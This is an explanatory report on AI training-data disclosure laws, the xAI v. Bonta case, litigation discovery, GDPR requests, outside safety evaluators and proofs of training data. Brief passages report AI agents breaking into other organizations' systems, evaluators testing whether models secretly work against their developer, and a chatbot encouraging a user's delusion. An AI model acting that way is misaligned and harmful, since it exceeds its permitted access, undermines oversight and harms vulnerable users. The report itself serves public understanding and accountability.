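Developers choose most of what goes into a model card, but California and the European Union require them to publish an account of their training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has applied since 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required a public summary for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Developers have given more specific answers on the EU's standard form than in response to California's list, but neither law lets people find out whether a developer trained on a particular book or picture.

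### California's twelve items

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the central part of the statute, which requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The requirement applies to releases since 1 January 2022, whether free or paid. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering at least twelve items.

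OpenAI answers the twelve items in California's disclosure law for all its systems together, in fewer than 300 words. The table lists the items beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Item in the statute | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
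| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection, or public domain | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Mentions access through partners, but not purchases or licences |
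| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and the reasons for it | Steps to reduce personal information; "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. Dates of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Used |

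This is more than OpenAI discloses about its data in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The law has led the company to acknowledge that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information. But the statute requires developers to state whether the datasets include such material, and "may" leaves that unanswered. "Trillions of tokens" could mean two trillion or 900 trillion, and because the figure combines every type of content, readers can't tell how many images OpenAI used.

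OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, but it had already listed five training datasets in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. It may be counting only data for systems that the law covers, which would leave out anything it released before 2022. Even so, OpenAI gives a single year for all its systems, so readers can't tell when it began using the newer data behind GPT-6 Astra.

It is unclear whether such answers are sufficient. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the statute does not define "high-level" and has no provisions on trade secrets. The statute also introduces its twelve items with "including, but not limited to", so a company could answer all twelve and still fall short.

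The only exemptions are for systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in American airspace, and national security or defence systems available only to a federal entity. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that small companies and open-weight models have no general exemption. Fine-tuning also counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. A company that fine-tunes Llama for a public service in California may therefore have to publish its own documentation, even though it cannot know what data Meta used for pretraining.

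AB 2013 sets no penalties. According to Popular AI, an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Department of Justice has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and lets courts order companies to comply. Even 1,000 violations would cost at most $2.5 million, so a court order to disclose more would probably matter more to a large developer than the fines. Private claimants can sue under the same law only if the violation caused them to lose money or property, and it would be hard to show that a vague summary did so.

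### Anthropic's and xAI's statements

The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), calls Anthropic's California statement more structured than OpenAI's short summary and expects other developers to base their own statements on these two. But according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), both companies gave only broad descriptions, well short of the dataset-level information they regard as commercially sensitive.

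A blogger raised a different concern in Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, labelled Anthropic's document 100 per cent AI-generated, and the PDF's title still began with "[DRAFT]". The blogger had found that even light editing often prevents Pangram from flagging a text, and took the result as a sign that nobody had edited the document much. Pangram could be wrong, and a language model can write an accurate document if given accurate records. But if Claude did write the statement, its value depends on whether anyone at Anthropic checked it against those records, as the value of a chat answer would.

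xAI published a statement on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California over the law. Popular AI reports that xAI, like OpenAI, lists broad groups of sources, including public internet data and third-party material. On the item about sources, then, a reader who compares the two companies learns that both used the public internet and both obtained data from others, which is true of most large chatbots.

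### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator put a drawing on her website in 2020 and wants to know whether OpenAI trained a model on it. OpenAI's statement covers public data, images, copyrighted material and the years since 2018. Her drawing fits every category, so the statement gives her no reason to rule it out. But she can't tell whether OpenAI used the drawing, because the statement would be the same if OpenAI had never collected it or had collected it and thrown it away.

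The name of a dataset would give her somewhere to look. For example, Anthropic names Common Crawl in its European summary for Claude Opus 5, and anyone can search Common Crawl's index for a web address. If her page appeared there, she would know that Anthropic could have obtained it from Common Crawl. But Common Crawl mainly stores the text and code of web pages, not the picture files they display, so Anthropic would have had to download the drawing separately, and it might have filtered out the page.

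The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said AB 2013 was meant to help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. Its supporters include the Concept Art Association, which represents artists, but a summary written for people choosing a chatbot does not have to tell an artist whether a particular picture was used in training. A separate proposal, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), came closer to requiring that answer. Under its February 2025 version, a copyright owner could sue a developer that failed to provide a required list of materials or notice for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater.

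### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the statute as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a detailed account of his reasons.

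**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and therefore property, and that publishing it would destroy its value. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not claim that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Proving that it has a secret would require xAI to describe it, but courts can receive such evidence under seal.

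The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies publish information, as well as its power to silence them. The outcome of a case often depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without being more extensive than necessary. Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give customers information about a product they might use, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

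xAI replied that no consumer could usefully compare models on the basis of their training datasets. Bernal thought this strained credulity, and some of the twelve items support him. A lawyer choosing a chatbot, for instance, might well want to know whether the developer trains on users' conversations. It is harder to see what she could do with the answer "trillions of tokens".

xAI also argued that the statute is vague because it leaves "dataset" and "data point" undefined and doesn't fully list what companies must disclose. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that an incomplete list can still give fair warning. xAI has a stronger case with "data point", since a developer could count an image as one data point or as the hundreds of tokens that represent it in the model, and would get very different totals.

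The refusal did not settle whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires that winning be likely. He left open whether xAI's particular datasets are trade secrets, whether California demands more than it needs to, and whether a company must document a system it licenses from someone else. He treated xAI's statement of 30 December as partial compliance but did not specify what full compliance would require.

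xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its claim that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom". The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions in which the Ninth Circuit had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which found no ruling as of 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

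Forrest's question concerns xAI's best argument. California argues that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. But the state declined to promise not to take action against xAI over its existing statement. xAI has little to complain about if that statement is enough, but if it isn't, the company has to guess how much more to publish, and it cannot make a trade secret secret again if it publishes too much. xAI adds that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors which data to collect.

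California's best answer is that people need facts about a product to choose it sensibly, and only the seller has them. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta calls such information "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that this law does not appear to unduly burden xAI's speech.

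Several supporters point to what companies have already published. S.T.O.P. (2026), a group that campaigns against surveillance, summarizes a brief arguing that xAI has complied without apparent harm to its business. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an encyclopedia article, cites commentators at the Institute for Law & AI who think that OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements weaken the trade-secret claim by suggesting that a company can comply without revealing anything sensitive. This argument holds only if the statements meet the statute's requirements, which no court has yet decided. It also poses a problem for California, because more general statements help consumers less.

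Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* compares the summaries to food labels, which manufacturers resisted for decades and few people would now want to abolish. Food labels list specific ingredients in standard units, while OpenAI's statement is closer to a label that lists "plants, animal products and additives". California could make the summaries more useful by defining its terms and setting standard units, which would also answer part of xAI's complaint about vagueness.

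Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI in the appeal could invalidate other existing transparency laws and deter new ones. But the appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the court could decide it on narrow grounds, for instance by finding again that xAI had described its trade secrets too vaguely.

### The European summary

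Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, so developers fill in the same form instead of each deciding what the phrase means. The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining through post-training. It has three parts: general facts about the model and its data, a list of sources, and an account of how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

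For text, the template has developers tick one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. For images, the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are therefore just the top boxes. The ranges show little about differences between large models, because the middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000 and the top one has no upper limit.

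The questions about sources are more revealing. A developer must name the large public datasets it used, identify its web crawlers, and say when they collected data. It must also list the top 10 per cent of web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer must say whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders and what kinds of content they cover, but it doesn't have to name the rights holders.

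The illustrator can learn somewhat more from this form than from the California statements. If she also posted the heron on a large portfolio site, she might find that site in the domain list. Her own website would probably be too small to be listed. The list also covers only what the developer's own crawlers collected, so it would not include a site that the developer obtained through Common Crawl. And a large site may hold millions of pictures, of which the developer might have kept a few thousand, so finding the site in the list would not show her whether the developer used the heron.

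The difference between the two laws is clearest where a company has published disclosures under both. OpenAI's California disclosure describes all its systems together, whereas its European summary covers only GPT-6 Astra and gives the types and quantities of data. Anthropic's European summary for Opus 5 is similarly specific about dates and user data. Both companies have evidently decided that they can publish these details without ruinous damage. That weakens any claim that similar details are vital secrets in California, although xAI could answer that its own choices are more distinctive, or that European law gave the others no alternative.

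### Documents that the public doesn't see

The AI Act also requires developers to keep much fuller documentation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for a description of the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. It can also ask how the developer obtained and selected its data, how many data points it used, how it filtered them and checked for biases, and how much computing power and energy the training took. These include many of the facts missing from the system cards. The AI Office must protect trade secrets, so it will not normally publish what it receives.

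Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of documents. For example, a firm that wants to make a tutoring service with Claude should be able to get information from Anthropic about the type and origin of the training data and how Anthropic selected and cleaned it. Anthropic may withhold trade secrets, so the firm could receive only slightly more information than the public does. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

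Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's $2,500 per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

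These powers have limits that matter to the illustrator. The AI Office is supposed to check whether a developer has fulfilled its duties, but not to check each work in the training data for copyright violations. A well-completed form also doesn't prove that its contents are true, since it would look just as complete if the developer had left a dataset off the list by mistake.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

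Two American state laws on the most powerful models address training only indirectly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report with each new model that gives details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to list their datasets or explain how they trained the model.

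SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. The state might be able to act if a company falsely claimed that it had removed instructions for biological weapons from its training data. SB 53 also lets a company black out trade secrets in its published documents, but the company must explain the nature of the omission where it can and keep the full version for five years. AB 2013 has no such procedure, although Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* notes that the law does not override California's existing protection for trade secrets.

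New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments in 2026, largely follows SB 53. Both laws focus on severe risks and safety incidents, so the RAISE Act will add little to what the public knows about training data.

### Who may see what

The table shows what each group can obtain about training under the three laws that already apply.

| Group | AB 2013 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
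|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A general summary covering twelve items | A completed form for each model, with large public datasets and the main crawled domains | Safety reports, with no required account of the data |
| Companies building on a model | The same summary | Also the type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it | The same reports |
| Authorities | The same summary, and more if they open an investigation | On request, also training methods, design choices, filtering, computing power and energy use | Also incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |

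A European regulator can therefore obtain a developer's reasons for a design choice, which a user could only guess at, while an illustrator in California has only the phrase "publicly available data" to work from. None of the three laws gives the public a right to search the training data, and even the AI Office will usually start from documents the developer wrote.

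## Ways to check a developer's account of training

Developers write model cards and legally required summaries for people who can't see their files. Checking these documents requires examining the files or evidence computed from them. Authors and newspapers have done this by suing, and people in Europe can ask a company what data it holds about them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators access. Another method, which exists mainly in research papers, would let a developer prove what it trained a model on without publishing the data.

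### Evidence from lawsuits

In August 2024, the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, a process called discovery. Much of what the authors learned became public in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), which Judge William Alsup issued in June 2025. It describes how Anthropic built up a library of books:

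| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January or February 2021 | Books3, a pirated collection | 196,640 books |
| June 2021 | Library Genesis, a pirate site | At least 5 million copies |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | At least 2 million copies |
| From 2024 | Printed books, often second-hand | Millions of copies |

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded the first two collections knowing they were pirated. Anthropic later became less keen on training with such books "for legal reasons", but kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Anthropic bought printed books in bulk, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Engineers then chose different parts of the library for different models. They copied each chosen book, removed text such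 as page numbers, and converted the rest to tokens.

Anthropic had told the public none of this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, published a month before the order, listed public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and data generated internally. It did not mention books. The order doesn't specify which books Anthropic used for that model, so it doesn't prove the card wrong. Pirate sites are on the public internet, so a card could call their contents "publicly available" and be literally accurate. Anthropic's European summary for Claude Opus 5 does list physical texts that the company acquired, but it came after the court had described the scanning.

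Even the court did not get a full account. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the make-up of the data for various models, then clawed it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled. He held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. He found that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled later that year, before a trial could bring out the missing evidence. The order does not cover post-training, because the authors' claims did not depend on it. Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books almost word for word, so the extraction experiments are better evidence of memorization.

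In other cases, plaintiffs have inspected the training data itself. According to Futurism, lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other authors were the first outsiders OpenAI allowed to see its data. They had to view it in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection.

The New York Times and several other publishers carried out a similar inspection. In early 2024, they had asked OpenAI how it had used their articles. In a court letter, the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs, complained that OpenAI had offered to let them look through the pretraining data instead of searching it for them. OpenAI told the court that September that it did not "currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in a single room.

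A motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026) describes what followed. The plaintiffs counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches that were already running, and its engineers later erased the programs and results on one of the machines. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had been able to search for their content all along, had already done so in an internal effort named Project Giraffe, and admitted this only when its witness testified a second time in April 2026.

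These are one side's claims in a dispute, and many of the passages about OpenAI's search tools are redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 mentioned only public and licensed text. Even after more than two years of litigation, the public version of the motion doesn't give the number of Times articles in OpenAI's training data, although the publishers' experts may well know it. Judges sometimes refuse to keep filings secret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to seal filings related to ChatGPT's training methods.

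The publishers also asked for ChatGPT conversations, which could show how often the chatbot repeats their articles in ordinary use. OpenAI produced 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation, and the court called the sample "unusable".

Discovery can produce internal emails and sworn testimony that no disclosure law requires, but it is available only to people with a legal claim and the means to pursue it for years. The illustrator with the drawing on her website also needs some grounds for believing that the company copied it before she can sue, and the evidence for that is in the company's files.

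### Requests for personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They don't need a lawyer or any evidence of wrongdoing.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The complaint covers the false information and OpenAI's failure to give him access to his data. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI answered the access request that June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that it could not handle the case alone, because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Ireland. The Irish regulator passed the case to a complaints unit in January 2025,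 and noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025.

OpenAI gave a clearer answer to a less well-known Dutch complaint. In June 2023, someone asked the company for all the personal data it had used to train any model. The case also went to Ireland, and the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's replies. OpenAI said that its training data does not link information to particular people and that it has no index for finding everything about someone, but that it can search for a specific identifier the person has verified, such as an email address. It searched for this person's email address and reported no matches. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

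OpenAI gave this answer in November 2024, more than 16 months after the request and two months after it had told the American court that it lacked efficient search tools. The two statements are compatible, because a program can scan for an email address by looking for one exact string, whereas the publishers wanted to find millions of articles, which may be in the data in shortened or altered form. But the answer shows that OpenAI could run at least some searches of its training data.

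A search for an email address misses most of what a corpus may contain about a person. A local newspaper story about a court case, for example, would give the defendant's name and perhaps their street, but rarely their email address. Searching for the name would find more, but would also return pages about other people with the same name. And if one of OpenAI's privacy filters removed email addresses from web pages before training, searching the filtered data for an address would find nothing, even where the rest of the page remained.

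The result also depends on OpenAI's honesty and care, since the Data Protection Commission's record does not describe the regulator checking the data. The commission closed the case after the complainant stopped replying. Even so, the complainant got a more useful answer than anything in OpenAI's public documents. The reply concerned one person and one search, whereas OpenAI acknowledges in its California statement only that its data "may" include personal information.

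### Outside evaluators and auditors

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Both companies had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. If the terms of access allow it, these evaluators could compare a company's statements about training with its records.

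Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training and examine how the company builds models. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic gave company hardware and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes their terms at length. The table compares these arrangements with the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

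| Arrangement | Access to training | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relevant training data, checkpoints and records of interventions in training | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
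| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, test results and safety documents | Quality of the tests used after training |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Finding and fixing unwanted behaviour |
| Illinois audits | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Compliance with the developer's published safety framework |

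Some of these evaluators will see training data and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that access can include source code and training data. But all the assessments are about safety, and none is meant to establish where the data came from, whether the company had permission to use it, or whether its published summary is complete.

Apollo's work comes closest to checking a claim about training methods. It will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls. If the records it receives include the graders' instructions and scores, Apollo could also check whether OpenAI trained on the chain of thought, which readers of a system card can't do. Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection.

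OpenAI has kept a good deal of control over the process. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. The magazine's parent company is one of the publishers suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also concludes they fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

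Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions. Most other evaluators will get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. If the excluded "customer data" includes the chats that Anthropic trains on, METR can't check whether the company left out chats from users who had refused to let it train on them.

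Evaluators who are given access may still be unable to review all the material. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and, as Mother Jones reports, handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing important details. A training corpus of trillions of tokens is far larger than the records of one incident.

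The Illinois audits will be compulsory, unlike the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to DLA Piper (2026), they will check whether large developers comply with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must assess the developer's internal controls. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. Training data isn't on the list, but it could come up indirectly. If a developer promised in its framework to remove instructions for making pathogens from the training data, an auditor might need to see the filter and a sample of what it removed. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must also hand over unredacted versions of documents it has published.

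In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessments of AI, according to CIO Dive. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to CalMatters, the bill requires the register by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out a covered audit. In the 2025 version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a covered audit is one that another state law requires. The register therefore governs who may do an audit but does not itself require anyone to audit training data. AB 2013, which requires the twelve-item summaries, doesn't require an audit either.

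### Proofs of training data

An auditor who examined a training corpus would still have to establish that the developer used it to train the model in question. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier, such as a regulator, that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

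During training, the developer first has to save the code and settings, the order in which the model received the data, and regular checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the verifier only a hash of each saved file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The verifier can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but if the developer later changes even one word, the hash will no longer match.

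Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program generates the random choices in training, such as the model's initial weights. This closes a loophole that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes, in which a developer trains a model on a secret dataset, continues with an approved one, and submits only the record of the second stage. With a committed seed, the verifier can generate the initial weights and check them against the first checkpoint in the record. They would not match if the model had already learned from secret data.

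The verifier can then re-run part of the training. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the batches the record lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies.

A cheaper test uses the fact that a model fits its most recent training text unusually well for a while. For a passage x that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints, the verifier can calculate:

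s(x) = L(θᵢ₋₁; x) − L(θᵢ; x)

Here θᵢ₋₁ and θᵢ are the weights at the two checkpoints, and L is again the loss. Suppose the average loss on similar text the model has never seen falls by 0.02, because the model is improving in general. If the average loss on the passages on the developer's list falls by 0.05, the model probably trained on them. If it falls by only 0.02, the list is suspect. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints can show whether a passage was in a large corpus, because the effect of training on it has not yet faded. Morris and colleagues predict that the finished weights usually can't show this.

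In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught many kinds of attempted cheating, including every known attack on an earlier method called proof of learning. They tested mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, about 1/3,000 the size of the largest K2 Horizon model.

Re-running every stretch of training would cost as much as training the model again, so a verifier would re-run only a sample. Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 stretches and hides undeclared data in ten of them. A verifier who re-runs 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. A 95 per cent chance would require re-running about 260, roughly a quarter of the training. That would cost about $700,000 for Olmo 3 and far more for a leading commercial model. A small amount of hidden data might also change the weights so little that the verifier mistakes the difference for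 rounding error.

Later work has tackled the rounding problem and the need to re-run training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded how one processor rounded certain numbers so that another could reproduce the training exactly, and did this for GPT-2 on three types of graphics processor. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) produced a mathematical proof that each training step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. A verifier can check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but for an image model with 10 million weights, producing it took 15 minutes per step, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Methods that repeat the training also have difficulty with reinforcement learning, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes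 as especially hard to reproduce.

Even a perfect proof would not show whether a developer pirated an ebook or bought it lawfully, if both copies had the same words. That difference was central to the Bartz case. The proof could also miss the source of synthetic data. A developer could train one model on undeclared novels, have it write millions of stories, and train a second model only on those stories. The second model's record would be accurate without mentioning the novels, so the verifier would also need a proof for the first model.

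Users of a closed chatbot would also need to know that the company is running the same model that was verified. Someone with access to the servers can check this with a hash of the weights, but users can't see in a chat window which weights produced an answer. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, anyone with enough computing power can already re-run parts of the training.

### What a true account would settle

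A reader could not work out how a chatbot will behave even from a complete and accurate account of its training. Ai2 published all the post-training data for Tülu 3, but researchers discovered only by testing the model that it tended to write code nobody had requested. Šekrst could count phrases in Olmo 2's data and still wrongly expected the model to learn to deny having feelings during pretraining. In both cases the published data helped to explain the behaviour, but only after somebody had observed it in the model.

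Testing the finished model is a more direct way to study its behaviour, but it also has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the situations tested. If disclosure served only to predict behaviour, developers could reasonably argue that money spent on documenting data would be better spent on tests.

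Many people who ask about training want to know what the company did. Whether Anthropic bought or pirated a book probably made no difference to how well Claude writes, but it decided which of the company's actions Judge Alsup excused as fair use. Accurate records would have settled the factual questions in that case much sooner, though the judge would still have had to decide the legal question of whether training on the books was fair use.

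The same is true of consent and privacy. If the illustrator learned that a company had trained on her drawing, she could ask for payment or object to its use in the next model, whether or not the chatbot can imitate her style. OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant that it would filter their data out of future training runs. Only the records of those runs can show whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because a chatbot that never mentions a person may still have been trained on pages about them.

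Training records can also help establish whether a developer is responsible for harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. The records might show that the developer had rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with users and ignored its own staff's warning about the effects. Nobody could have used the records to predict which user would be harmed, but they would help a court decide whether the developer should have foreseen the danger.
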